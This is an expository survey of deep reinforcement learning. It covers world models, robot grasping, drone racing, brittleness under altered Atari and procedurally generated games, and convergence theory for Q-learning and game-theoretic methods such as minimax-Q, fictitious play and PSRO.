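Lillicrap and colleagues ran DDPG on 26 simulated physics tasks, such as balancing poles, reaching for targets and running. They trained it separately from state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, and from images, using three 64-by-64 colour frames from a fixed camera. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and a planning program with full access to the simulator's physics got 1. With each task's score averaged over five runs, the median across tasks was 0.71 from state variables and 0.46 from images. Scores were lower from images on 21 of the 26 tasks. A one-legged hopping robot's score fell from 0.68 to 0.11, but a two-legged walker's rose from 0.71 to 0.94. Each run lasted at most 2.5 million steps, a twentieth of DQN's training on each Atari game, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

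DreamerV3 comes much closer to working on any task without adjustment. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots, without changing any of its settings. On 20 robot tasks, it matched the best specialised methods when given state variables and beat them when given only images. It also outperformed PPO in every group. However, EfficientZero scored higher on Atari 100K, helped by a procedure that resets levels early. Like DQN, DreamerV3 used separate networks for each task, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single model for all the domains to future work.

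DQN learns to predict only returns. It never predicts the next screen, and nothing in the network represents the transition rule separately from the reward. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores what happened in a replay memory.
2. The world model compresses each stored observation into a short code. It learns to reconstruct the observation from the code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues.
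3. An actor and a critic train on sequences of 16 steps that the world model generates, with no need for new data from the environment.

DreamerV3 takes its actions directly from the actor's output, without searching ahead. A critic estimates the rewards beyond the 16 generated steps.

Unlike the image codes that researchers once used with neural fitted Q-learning, DreamerV3's code has to support reward prediction as well as reconstruction. But Hafner and colleagues removed each of these learning signals in turn and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 also does without DQN's reward clipping. It predicts large numbers in a compressed form, $\text{sign}(x)\log(|x|+1)$. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the two stay distinct but the larger one no longer overwhelms training.

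DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game set in randomly generated worlds, where a player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and craft a series of tools. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, without examples of human play. The other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues trained got no further than an iron pickaxe. The agent received the screen image and numbers such as its health and inventory contents, and it was rewarded for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. The researchers made crafting a single action and sped up the breaking of blocks, because an agent that samples its actions at random would almost never hold a button down for hundreds of steps in a row. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025), and *TransDreamerV3* (2025)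 notes that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally.

### Grasping with a real arm

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained QT-Opt at Google on seven real robot arms. The arms made about 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, over four months and some 800 robot hours. A random policy would rarely have picked anything up, so a hand-written program that succeeded 15 to 30 percent of the time collected the first data. The learned policy took over once it succeeded 50 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for each step.

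After another 28,000 grasps with the latest policy, the arms succeeded in 96 percent of attempts on objects that had not appeared in training. An earlier learning system, which considered only the next grasp, succeeded in 78 percent. The QT-Opt policy could adjust its actions at every step. For example, it knocked over a ketchup bottle to make the bottle easier to pick up, and when researchers pushed an object out of the gripper, it grasped another.

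The network received a 472-by-472 colour image from a camera behind the arm, plus two numbers that gave the gripper's height and whether it was open. In a separate test, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained networks with different inputs on the same stored grasps. The success rate was 53 percent with the image alone, 58 percent when the network was also given whether the gripper was open, and 70 percent when it was given the height as well. The image shows both, at least roughly, so the network could in principle have learned to extract them, but with this much data it was better to supply them.

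### Racing drones

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their system, Swift, against three human champions who had practised on the course for a week. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including a majority against each champion, and recorded the fastest time by half a second.

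Swift used a camera, but its policy received no images. One program estimated the drone's motion from video and inertial sensors, a neural network located the corners of the gates, and a filter combined the two using a map of the track. The policy received 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command. It trained with PPO for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes. The researchers then used about 50 seconds of real flight to measure how the simulator differed from reality, corrected the simulator, and trained the policy further in it.

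That correction required an external motion-capture system. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that raced without one, using a single onboard camera and inertial sensors, at an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It reached 100 km/h. Its policy, a small network that sent commands straight to the motors, again received an estimated state. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, with times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the first two rounds. None of the three pilots recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone did not record one in the final either, so reliability mattered as well as speed.

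Attempts to remove the state estimate have involved other kinds of help. In *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024) flew a drone at up to 40 km/h. The policy's input was its last three commands and an 84-by-84 image, the same size as DQN's. A separate network had already reduced each camera frame to the inner edges of the gates. During training, the critic, but not the policy, also received the drone's exact position and speed.

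Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, used DreamerV3 to train a policy to fly a drone through gates from full colour images, after finding that PPO and another method without a world model struggled. The policy learned to point the camera towards the gates without being rewarded for it. It flew a real drone at up to 32 km/h. During these flights, a computer rendered the camera view from the drone's measured position, so the policy had to cope with real aerodynamics but not with real motion blur or lighting.

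In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (October 2025) flew a drone that did all its computing on board and reached 76 km/h, with accelerations of up to six times gravity. Its policy turned black-and-white gate images, rotation rates and propeller speeds into motor commands. A separate network produced the gate images, as in the work of Geles and colleagues. None of these drones raced on unprocessed images from its own camera.

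### Cars and a real Atari console

DDPG learned to complete a lap in a racing simulator from images in some runs, but learned nothing useful in others. FastRLAP, a 2023 system from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small radio-controlled car on real courses in under 20 minutes. A network pretrained on other driving data processed the camera images, and the policy also received the car's speed and the direction of the next checkpoint. In 2024, Sony researchers trained an agent that beat the best human lap times in the video game Gran Turismo, using the driver's view and readings of the car's own motion. During training, the critic also received information about the track.

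Keen Technologies, a company founded by the programmer John Carmack, demonstrated a system in 2025 that learns Atari games on a physical console, watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick with motors. This is harder than learning in a simulator, which pauses until the agent acts, because the camera, computer and motors all add delay between a frame and the response to it. The reward is also not available as a number, so a separate program has to read the score from the picture, and its mistakes become errors in the reward.

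### Control without images

Some physical systems already have instruments that measure the quantities a controller needs. In 2020, researchers at Google and its sister company Loon used a descendant of DQN to keep high-altitude balloons near a chosen location, including in a 39-day test over the Pacific. The balloon could only rise, sink or stay at its current height, so it steered by moving to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. With three actions, the usual maximum over Q-values was easy to compute. The network received engineered features, such as the balloon's position and battery charge, the estimated wind at each height, and the uncertainty of each estimate.

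In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used an actor-critic method to control the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot gas with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Its inputs were 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the desired shape and position of the plasma. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's shape from such measurements, a step the learned policy skipped. The measurements were raw in the sense that they were unprocessed, but there were far fewer of them than the 28,224 inputs to DQN.

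| System | Where the policy ran | What it received | Type of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, image version | Simulator | Three colour frames | Raw images |
| DreamerV3, image-based robot tasks | Simulator | Colour images | Raw images |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | Video game | Screen, inventory, health | Both |
| *Dream to Fly* | Real drone | Computer-drawn colour images | Raw images, but not from a camera |
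| QT-Opt | Real arm | Camera image, gripper status and height | Both |
| FastRLAP | Real model car | Encoded camera image, motion, next checkpoint | Both |
| Geles and colleagues' drone | Real drone | Image of gate edges, past commands | Processed images |
| SkyDreamer | Real drone | Image of gates, rotation rates, propeller speeds | Processed images and sensor data |
| Swift, MonoRace | Real drones | Estimated position, speed and next gate | Engineered state |
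| Loon balloon | Real balloon | Position, charge, estimated winds | Engineered state |
| Tokamak controller | Real fusion device | 92 measurements, target shape | Raw sensor data, no images |

The claim that raw images suffice therefore holds best in simulators. On the real machines in the table, the policy usually received other measurements too, or an image from which another network had removed most of the detail. In drone racing, the policies that raced the champions relied on an engineered state. These choices reflect what performs best as much as what is possible. QT-Opt learned to grasp from the image alone, but less well, and researchers trying to win a race have no reason to withhold useful information from their policy.

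### Adjusting within an episode

All of these policies had fixed weights once training ended, but a policy with a memory can still change its behavior. SkyDreamer is a small-scale example. As a drone's battery runs down, its motors can no longer reach full speed. The world model's memory accumulates evidence about the current limit, and the policy adjusts the flight path accordingly. SkyDreamer also works out the camera's angle during flight, since crashes can shift it. The motor limit and camera angle both varied during training, so the policy had learned to handle a range of values.

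In 2023, DeepMind applied the same principle to tasks that differed much more from one another, with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a task consists of a layout, a goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. The agent receives images from its own viewpoint, a description of the goal and any rules that aren't hidden. In one test, a hidden rule turns the right pair of objects into the object the goal requires, while another makes the wrong pair disappear.

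An AdA episode consists of several trials at the same task. The objects return to their starting positions after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Because the agent is rewarded in training for its performance over all the trials, it can do better overall by using the first one to find out how the rules work. The agent trained on a vast number of generated tasks, selected to favour those at the edge of its ability. On hand-designed tasks it had not seen in training, AdA improved over a few trials at a rate comparable to that of human players, with no change to its weights.

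AdA is strong evidence that a network with frozen weights can learn something new during an episode. However, the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, and the hidden rules stayed the same from one trial to the next. Against an opponent who changes strategy whenever the agent succeeds, the agent would have to keep updating its memory as the opponent responded to it.

More recent agents that play many games rely heavily on recordings of people. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain Minecraft diamonds from recorded data and practice inside its world model, without playing the game during training. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, builds on the language model Gemini. It uses the screen image and a virtual keyboard and mouse to follow instructions in a range of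 commercial games, including some it did not train on. NVIDIA's NitroGen, released a month later, learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. A single network can now play many games from pixels, but these networks did not learn from pixels and score alone, so they are weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do without human examples.

### Simulators, rewards and passive surroundings

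Most of the physical successes depended on a simulator that was accurate in the right respects. In a simulated test with realistic sensor errors, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with two other learned policies and a conventional planner. None of those three could complete a lap without the measurements from real flights that Swift had used. Bahnam and colleagues instead varied the drone's physical parameters in training, many of them by 40 or 50 percent, so that the real drone was likely to fall within the range. Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it left out the errors of the vision system. A good simulator is much harder to build for a kitchen or a crowded street than for a drone on a known track.

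The rewards also contained much human knowledge. In DDPG's grasping tasks, the agent earned reward for moving its hand towards the object and then for moving the object towards the target. Swift earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. QT-Opt's reward was based on little more than success or failure, but it needed a hand-written program to produce the first successes. DreamerV3 provides the best evidence of generality here, since it learned a broad range of tasks with the same settings. Even so, every task had a reward that a computer could calculate, and most everyday jobs have no such reward.

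In most of these tests, such as picking objects from a bin or steering a balloon through wind, the environment did not adapt to the agent. Drone racing has opponents, but Swift's policy received no information about them and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the other drone and four from collisions with gates. In Abu Dhabi, MonoRace won the time trial and the tournament against humans but came third in a race between four autonomous drones, because it had no means of avoiding collisions. Its training had prepared it for the track but not for a rival who deliberately flew across its path.

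## Experiments that change the game without an adversary

When a trained attacker beats a game-playing agent, it may have found a real weakness or just done something the agent had never seen. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how well the agent copes with harmless changes, so attack experiments often include opponents that move at random or not at all. In the tests below, researchers altered a game or swapped one player for another without searching for ways to make the agent fail.

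### Random repeats and changed game modes

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested how well a program can score on the deterministic Atari console by pure memorisation. Their program, the Brute, stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, with an occasional random move to find improvements. They introduced *sticky actions*, which make the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix, and rose slightly in Space Invaders, from 673 to 687. Both programs were trained as well as tested with sticky actions, so the result shows that DQN can learn without determinism, but not that a DQN trained without sticky actions would cope with them.

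Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested frozen agents in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. Many Atari games have alternative modes, which their makers added to entertain people long before anyone used the games to test AI. The researchers trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it in other modes without further training. To check whether a mode was simply harder, they also trained a DQN on it from scratch.

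| Changed mode | Default-mode score | Frozen DQN in changed mode | New DQN trained on changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: faster, heavier traffic and buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 699 | 259 | 754 |

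In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and going up while avoiding cars works in every mode. Yet the frozen agent lost half its score when some cars sped up and slowed down, in a mode that looked the same as the default. In heavier traffic it scored 0.2, while repeating the single best action all game would have scored 5.0. Its score in heavier traffic had risen early in training, then fallen as it kept improving at the default game. This pattern is typical of *overfitting*, or learning details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere.

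### Easier games, lower scores

HackAtari is a set of altered Atari games from the Technical University of Darmstadt. It changes the games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play, and most of the changes should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether agents playing Pong rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The built-in program moves the left paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely follows the ball's, and an agent could return the ball by watching the paddle.

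The researchers made the left paddle stand still after returning the ball, until the agent hit the ball back. An agent trained with PPO had won the ordinary game by 16.0 points on average, but it lost the altered one by 12.6. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agent still had some skill, since random play loses by 20.1 points and human volunteers lost the altered game by 12.2.

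Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded HackAtari to more than 200 variations. They tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once. All the agents had trained on the ordinary games with sticky actions. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary version for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The agents' scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

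| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | Better |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | Better |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | No data |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | Better |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | Better |
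| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | Better |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | Better |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | Worse |

People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games. IMPALA was the least affected of the six agents, but even its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the games. DQN and PPO played Breakout as well as before when all the bricks turned red, but could hardly return the ball when the paddle and ball turned red. In the shooting game Star Gunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

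The comparison between people and agents is not entirely even. People always played the altered version last, so they had had more practice by then, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were frozen. These differences cannot explain why the agents' scores fell, but they may account for part of the people's improvement.

An agent can also score low for reasons other than relying on the wrong cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points for punching monkeys and for reaching her joey. Removing the enemies eliminates most of the agent's usual rewards. In the 2024 tests, PPO scored 0 in this version even when trained on it from the start, because it never found the remaining rewards.

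### Training on more levels

Altering Atari games by hand produces only a limited number of tests. Researchers at OpenAI instead wrote CoinRun, a game that generates levels from random numbers. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the right end. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used PPO to train agents on different numbers of levels for the same total number of steps, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The smaller network in the table is from the 2015 DQN paper, and the larger one is from IMPALA.

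| Training levels | Smaller network: training levels solved | Smaller network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent can therefore solve nearly every level it has trained on and still fail on a third of new ones. Mazes required even more training levels. With a memory added, the larger network solved 68 percent of new mazes after training on 1,000, and 99 percent after training on 128,000.

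Procgen, a later set of 16 games including CoinRun, gave similar results. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. One experiment imitated the usual Atari setup by presenting the same levels in the same order in every game. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers drew levels at random.

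### Memorised routes, misleading cues and gaps in experience

Memorisation is the most natural explanation for the Procgen result with a fixed order of levels. Farebrother and colleagues suspected it in Hero too, because their agent could reach level 3 or 4 but did very badly from level 5, which adds few new rules. But memorisation is a poor explanation for the failures in Pong, because the agents in the 2025 tests had trained with sticky actions.

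The Pong and Breakout results suggest that agents relied on cues that happened to work in training. To separate problems of vision from problems of strategy, Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions, instead of the full image. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply, so better vision would solve only part of the problem.

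A misleading cue can survive training partly because the agent rarely meets situations where the cue fails. In ordinary Pong, the left paddle keeps following the ball as the ball approaches the agent, so an agent that watches the paddle rarely loses points as a result. PPO could learn the altered game, and won by 18.1 points when Delfosse and colleagues trained it on that version from the start. It could also learn an altered Ms. Pac-Man. A PPO agent's score fell from 2,312 to 456 in a different maze, but an agent trained on that maze scored 2,228.

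Extra levels help only if they break the link between the cue and the reward. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, however many levels the generator produces. Delfosse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and others found that agents had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

Researchers have also borrowed remedies for overfitting from image classification. Agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels when training penalised large weights or randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout). *Data augmentation*, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, also helped. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more than any of these. Combining several remedies brought only a small further gain, so they may address the same weakness. For comparison, training on 4,000 levels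 instead of 500 raised the larger network's success on new levels from 80 to 96 percent.

Farebrother and colleagues trained Atari agents with both dropout and a penalty on large weights. Together these raised the frozen agent's score from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway with changing car speeds and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields, but lowered it from 43 to 31 in Breakout with invisible bricks. In most of the changed modes, training a new agent from scratch still worked better.

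### Unfamiliar players

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) replaced Pong's built-in program with a second learner, so that each paddle had its own DQN. Both networks received the same screen, and each treated the other as part of its environment. After 12.5 million decisions, the networks hit the ball about seven times per point. Both overestimated their returns, predicting about 0.5 in most situations, although two equally good players should average about 0.

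In a later version under the same title, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) compared learning against another DQN with learning against the built-in program. They found that playing another learner produced more robust strategies, probably because an opponent that is still learning keeps changing its play, so the agent encounters a wider range of positions.

But two agents that learn together can also become too used to each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a laser tag game on small grids, where a player earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They repeated the same training several times with different random numbers. Each run produced a pair of players, and the researchers then matched players from different runs. Write $\bar D$ for the average combined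 score of players who trained together and $\bar O$ for that of players who did not. The *average proportional loss* is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

On the smallest map, the combined score fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent. On the largest map, where players saw less of their surroundings, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7 percent. The players from different runs had trained in the same way for the same amount of time. In two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, the loss was close to zero, presumably because the players had little need to coordinate.

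The loss is calculated from the two players' combined score, so a large loss does not mean that one player beat the other. In a zero-sum game the combined score is always 0, which would make the formula undefined. Laser tag is not zero-sum, because a player who is hit loses no points.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training players against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. They built the mixture in levels, and the policies at each level learned to play against those at the same level and below. With ten levels, the loss fell to 5.5 percent on the smallest map and 15.0 percent on the largest. Five levels did almost as well on the largest map, with a loss of 15.6 percent, but with three levels the loss was 24.6 percent. Scores with familiar partners fell by only about 7 percent on both maps, while scores with unfamiliar partners rose by a third on the smallest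 and nearly tripled on the largest. However, these unfamiliar partners all came from the same training procedure, and an attacker can search for behaviour that this procedure would never produce.

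## What theory guarantees, and does not, against an opponent that adapts

Q-learning has been proven to find an optimal policy only in fixed environments. Other methods have guarantees that hold against every possible opponent, but the proofs assume exact calculation and unlimited training, which large networks never have. Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is enough to show where these guarantees come from and how they fail.

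### Best responses and safe mixtures

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round. Then the opponent switches to playing scissors every time.

| The learner plays | Against the rock-heavy opponent | Against constant scissors | Against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
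| Paper | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q-learning finds that paper is best against the rock-heavy opponent, but it cannot find the even mix in the last row, because a greedy Q-learner always plays the single action with the highest Q-value. Even if all three Q-values were exactly 0, a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same move every time. Exploration barely helps, since a learner that prefers paper but moves at random a tenth of the time still loses an average of 0.9 a round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

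In a Markov decision process, this limitation does not prevent optimal play, because at least one optimal policy always picks a single action in each state. Littman notes that the same is true of games like backgammon and tic-tac-toe, where players take turns and can see the whole position. Players need to mix their actions when they move simultaneously or hide information.

### Why the convergence proof needs a fixed environment

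Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ used for each entry must also shrink at a suitable rate:

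$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets an estimate move any distance necessary to reach the true value, and the second makes random errors shrink toward zero. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. In rock-paper-scissors, where each round is a complete game, these step sizes make each action's estimate the average of all the rewards that action has earned.

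Watkins and Dayan imagine writing every transition on a card and stacking the cards in order. The deck defines an artificial decision process. To take an action in some state, one looks down from the top for a card with that state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to its step size, and otherwise keeps looking. The learner's current estimates are exactly the optimal Q-values of this artificial process. As the deck grows, the process's transition probabilities and average rewards approach the real ones, so the estimates approach the real Q-values.

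This last step works only if all the cards come from the same process. A million rounds against the rock-heavy opponent, followed by a million against constant scissors, would produce a deck describing an opponent that never existed, one who plays rock 25 percent of the time, paper 12.5 percent and scissors 62.5 percent. If the opponent kept alternating between the two strategies, with each stretch twice as long as the last, the averages would never settle.

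### A memory full of old games

Experience replay creates a similar problem, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose a learner has a full memory of one million rounds against the rock-heavy opponent, all played while the learner already preferred paper. It explores at a constant rate and estimates each action's value as the average reward in that action's stored rounds. The opponent now switches to scissors, and new rounds gradually overwrite the old ones.

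Let $f$ be the fraction of the memory that comes from scissors rounds. Until its preference changes, the learner chooses each action as often as before, so $f$ is also the fraction of new rounds among the stored rounds for each action. The estimates for paper and rock are therefore

$$Q(\text{paper}) = 0.25(1-f) - f = 0.25 - 1.25f, \qquad Q(\text{rock}) = 0(1-f) + f = f$$

The learner switches to rock when $f > 0.25 - 1.25f$, which means $f > 1/9$. The switch takes about 111,000 rounds. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the learner loses about 100,000 points in the meantime. Once it switches to rock, the opponent can switch to paper.

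A memory of 10,000 rounds would shorten the delay to about 1,100 rounds, but would hold much less varied experience. A learner that averaged every round it had played would take 125,000 rounds to change, and longer still if it had trained for longer before the switch. With a constant step size of 0.1 and no replay, a learner starting from accurate estimates would abandon paper after three losses. But a constant step size breaks the second condition of the theorem, so its estimates would keep fluctuating even in a fixed environment. Quick adaptation also lets an opponent deliberately lead the learner into a poor policy and then exploit it, as Littman pointed out in 1994.

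Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two ways of coping with old data in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, with three or five soldiers on each side. A separate Q-learner controlled each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy, so only the teammates' policies changed.

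One method, *importance sampling*, weights each stored transition by the current probability of the other players' actions divided by their probability when the transition was stored. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an old round in which the opponent played rock would get a weight of 0/0.5 = 0, and one in which it played scissors would get 1/0.25 = 4. Only scissors rounds would count, so the learner would immediately find that paper loses. But the learner would need to know the other players' current probabilities, which teammates can share during training but a real opponent would not.

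The other method adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input: the training iteration and exploration rate at the time of the transition. The network can then learn that the same situation had different values at different stages of training. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without a memory of earlier observations, while importance sampling helped them only slightly. Neither method helped networks with such a memory in the three-soldier battles, because the teammates' behaviour already showed how far training had progressed. Ordinary replay still did better than no replay in every case, so old data can be worth keeping even when part of it is wrong.

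*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys other approaches, including learning a model of the opponent's policy. Such methods can help a learner keep up with other players, but they provide no guarantee against an opponent that chooses its strategy after seeing the learner's.

### Planning for the worst case

Minimax-Q, the method behind the more robust of Littman's soccer players, does provide such a guarantee. It keeps a separate estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ for each pair of actions, $a$ by the learner and $b$ by the opponent. After each step it makes the update

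$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big), \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_b \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

where $\pi$ is a set of probabilities over the learner's actions. In rock-paper-scissors the table has nine entries, such as −1 for paper against scissors. These values depend on the rules, not on the opponent's habits. When the opponent switches to scissors, the program updates different entries, but the correct values stay the same.

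To find $V$, the program computes the mixture with the highest guaranteed score, $v$. The mixture must earn at least $v$ against each of the opponent's actions, which makes this a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time, with $v = 0$.

Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 1996 that minimax-Q converges in two-player zero-sum games where the learner observes the opponent's actions. As with Q-learning, the proof requires a table, suitable step sizes and unlimited experience, but the experience must cover every pair of the two players' actions in every state. Littman's players had not converged after a million steps, which explains why they still lost slightly to their challengers.

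Playing safe can also mean winning less against a weak opponent. The even mix earns nothing from the rock-heavy opponent, while paper earns 0.25. In the soccer game, Littman compared two programs that had trained against a random mover. Against that opponent, the ordinary Q-learner completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps and won 99.4 percent. The minimax-Q player completed only 6,500 games and won 99.3 percent, so it scored much more slowly. But against a hand-written strategy, the Q-learner won 26.1 percent of its games and the minimax-Q player won 48.1 percent.

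### Learning against a mixture of past policies

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, needs only a way to compute best responses. At each iteration, the program finds a best response to the average of all its earlier policies, meaning an opponent that picks one of those policies at random at the start of each game and follows it to the end.

Suppose fictitious play starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and repeats its last move when best responses tie. It then produces one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, and so on in ever longer runs. The latest policy is always a single move, so it is fully exploitable. But the average of the policies approaches an even mix of the three moves. The average's exploitability is 0.3 after 10 iterations and 0.08 after 109, but it takes more than 6,000 iterations to fall below 0.01. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the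 exploitability of the average goes to zero if the best responses are exact.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, approximates this with two networks per player. A deep Q-network learns a best response, and a second network learns an average policy by imitating all the best responses the player has used so far. The second network outputs probabilities, so it can represent a mixture. In a typical setup, the agent follows the average policy in about 90 percent of games and the Q-network in the rest. The average policy changes slowly, which keeps the Q-network's replay data from going out of date too quickly.

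*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their laser tag experiments, choose the mixture more carefully. The method extends an older algorithm called double oracle and repeats three steps:

1. Play the existing policies against one another to fill in a table of average scores.
2. Treat the choice of policy as a small game, and find an equilibrium of it, meaning a mixture for each player that no other policy in the table can exploit.
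3. Train a new policy against the opponent's mixture and add it to the set.

If the set starts with only rock, the first best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the enlarged set is to play paper every time, and the next best response is scissors. With all three moves in the set, the equilibrium is the even mix, and no other policy can gain anything against it. In a finite game, this process must end in an equilibrium of the full game because there are eventually no policies left to add. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), the added policies need not be best responses, as long as new ones keep being added.

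However, Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that double oracle can need exponentially many iterations in some games. With deep learning, every iteration involves a complete training run, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that such runs need a lot of data and may not find a good response. Filling the score table also requires many games, 10 million if each player has 100 policies and every pairing is played 1,000 times. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the largest part of the method's computation.

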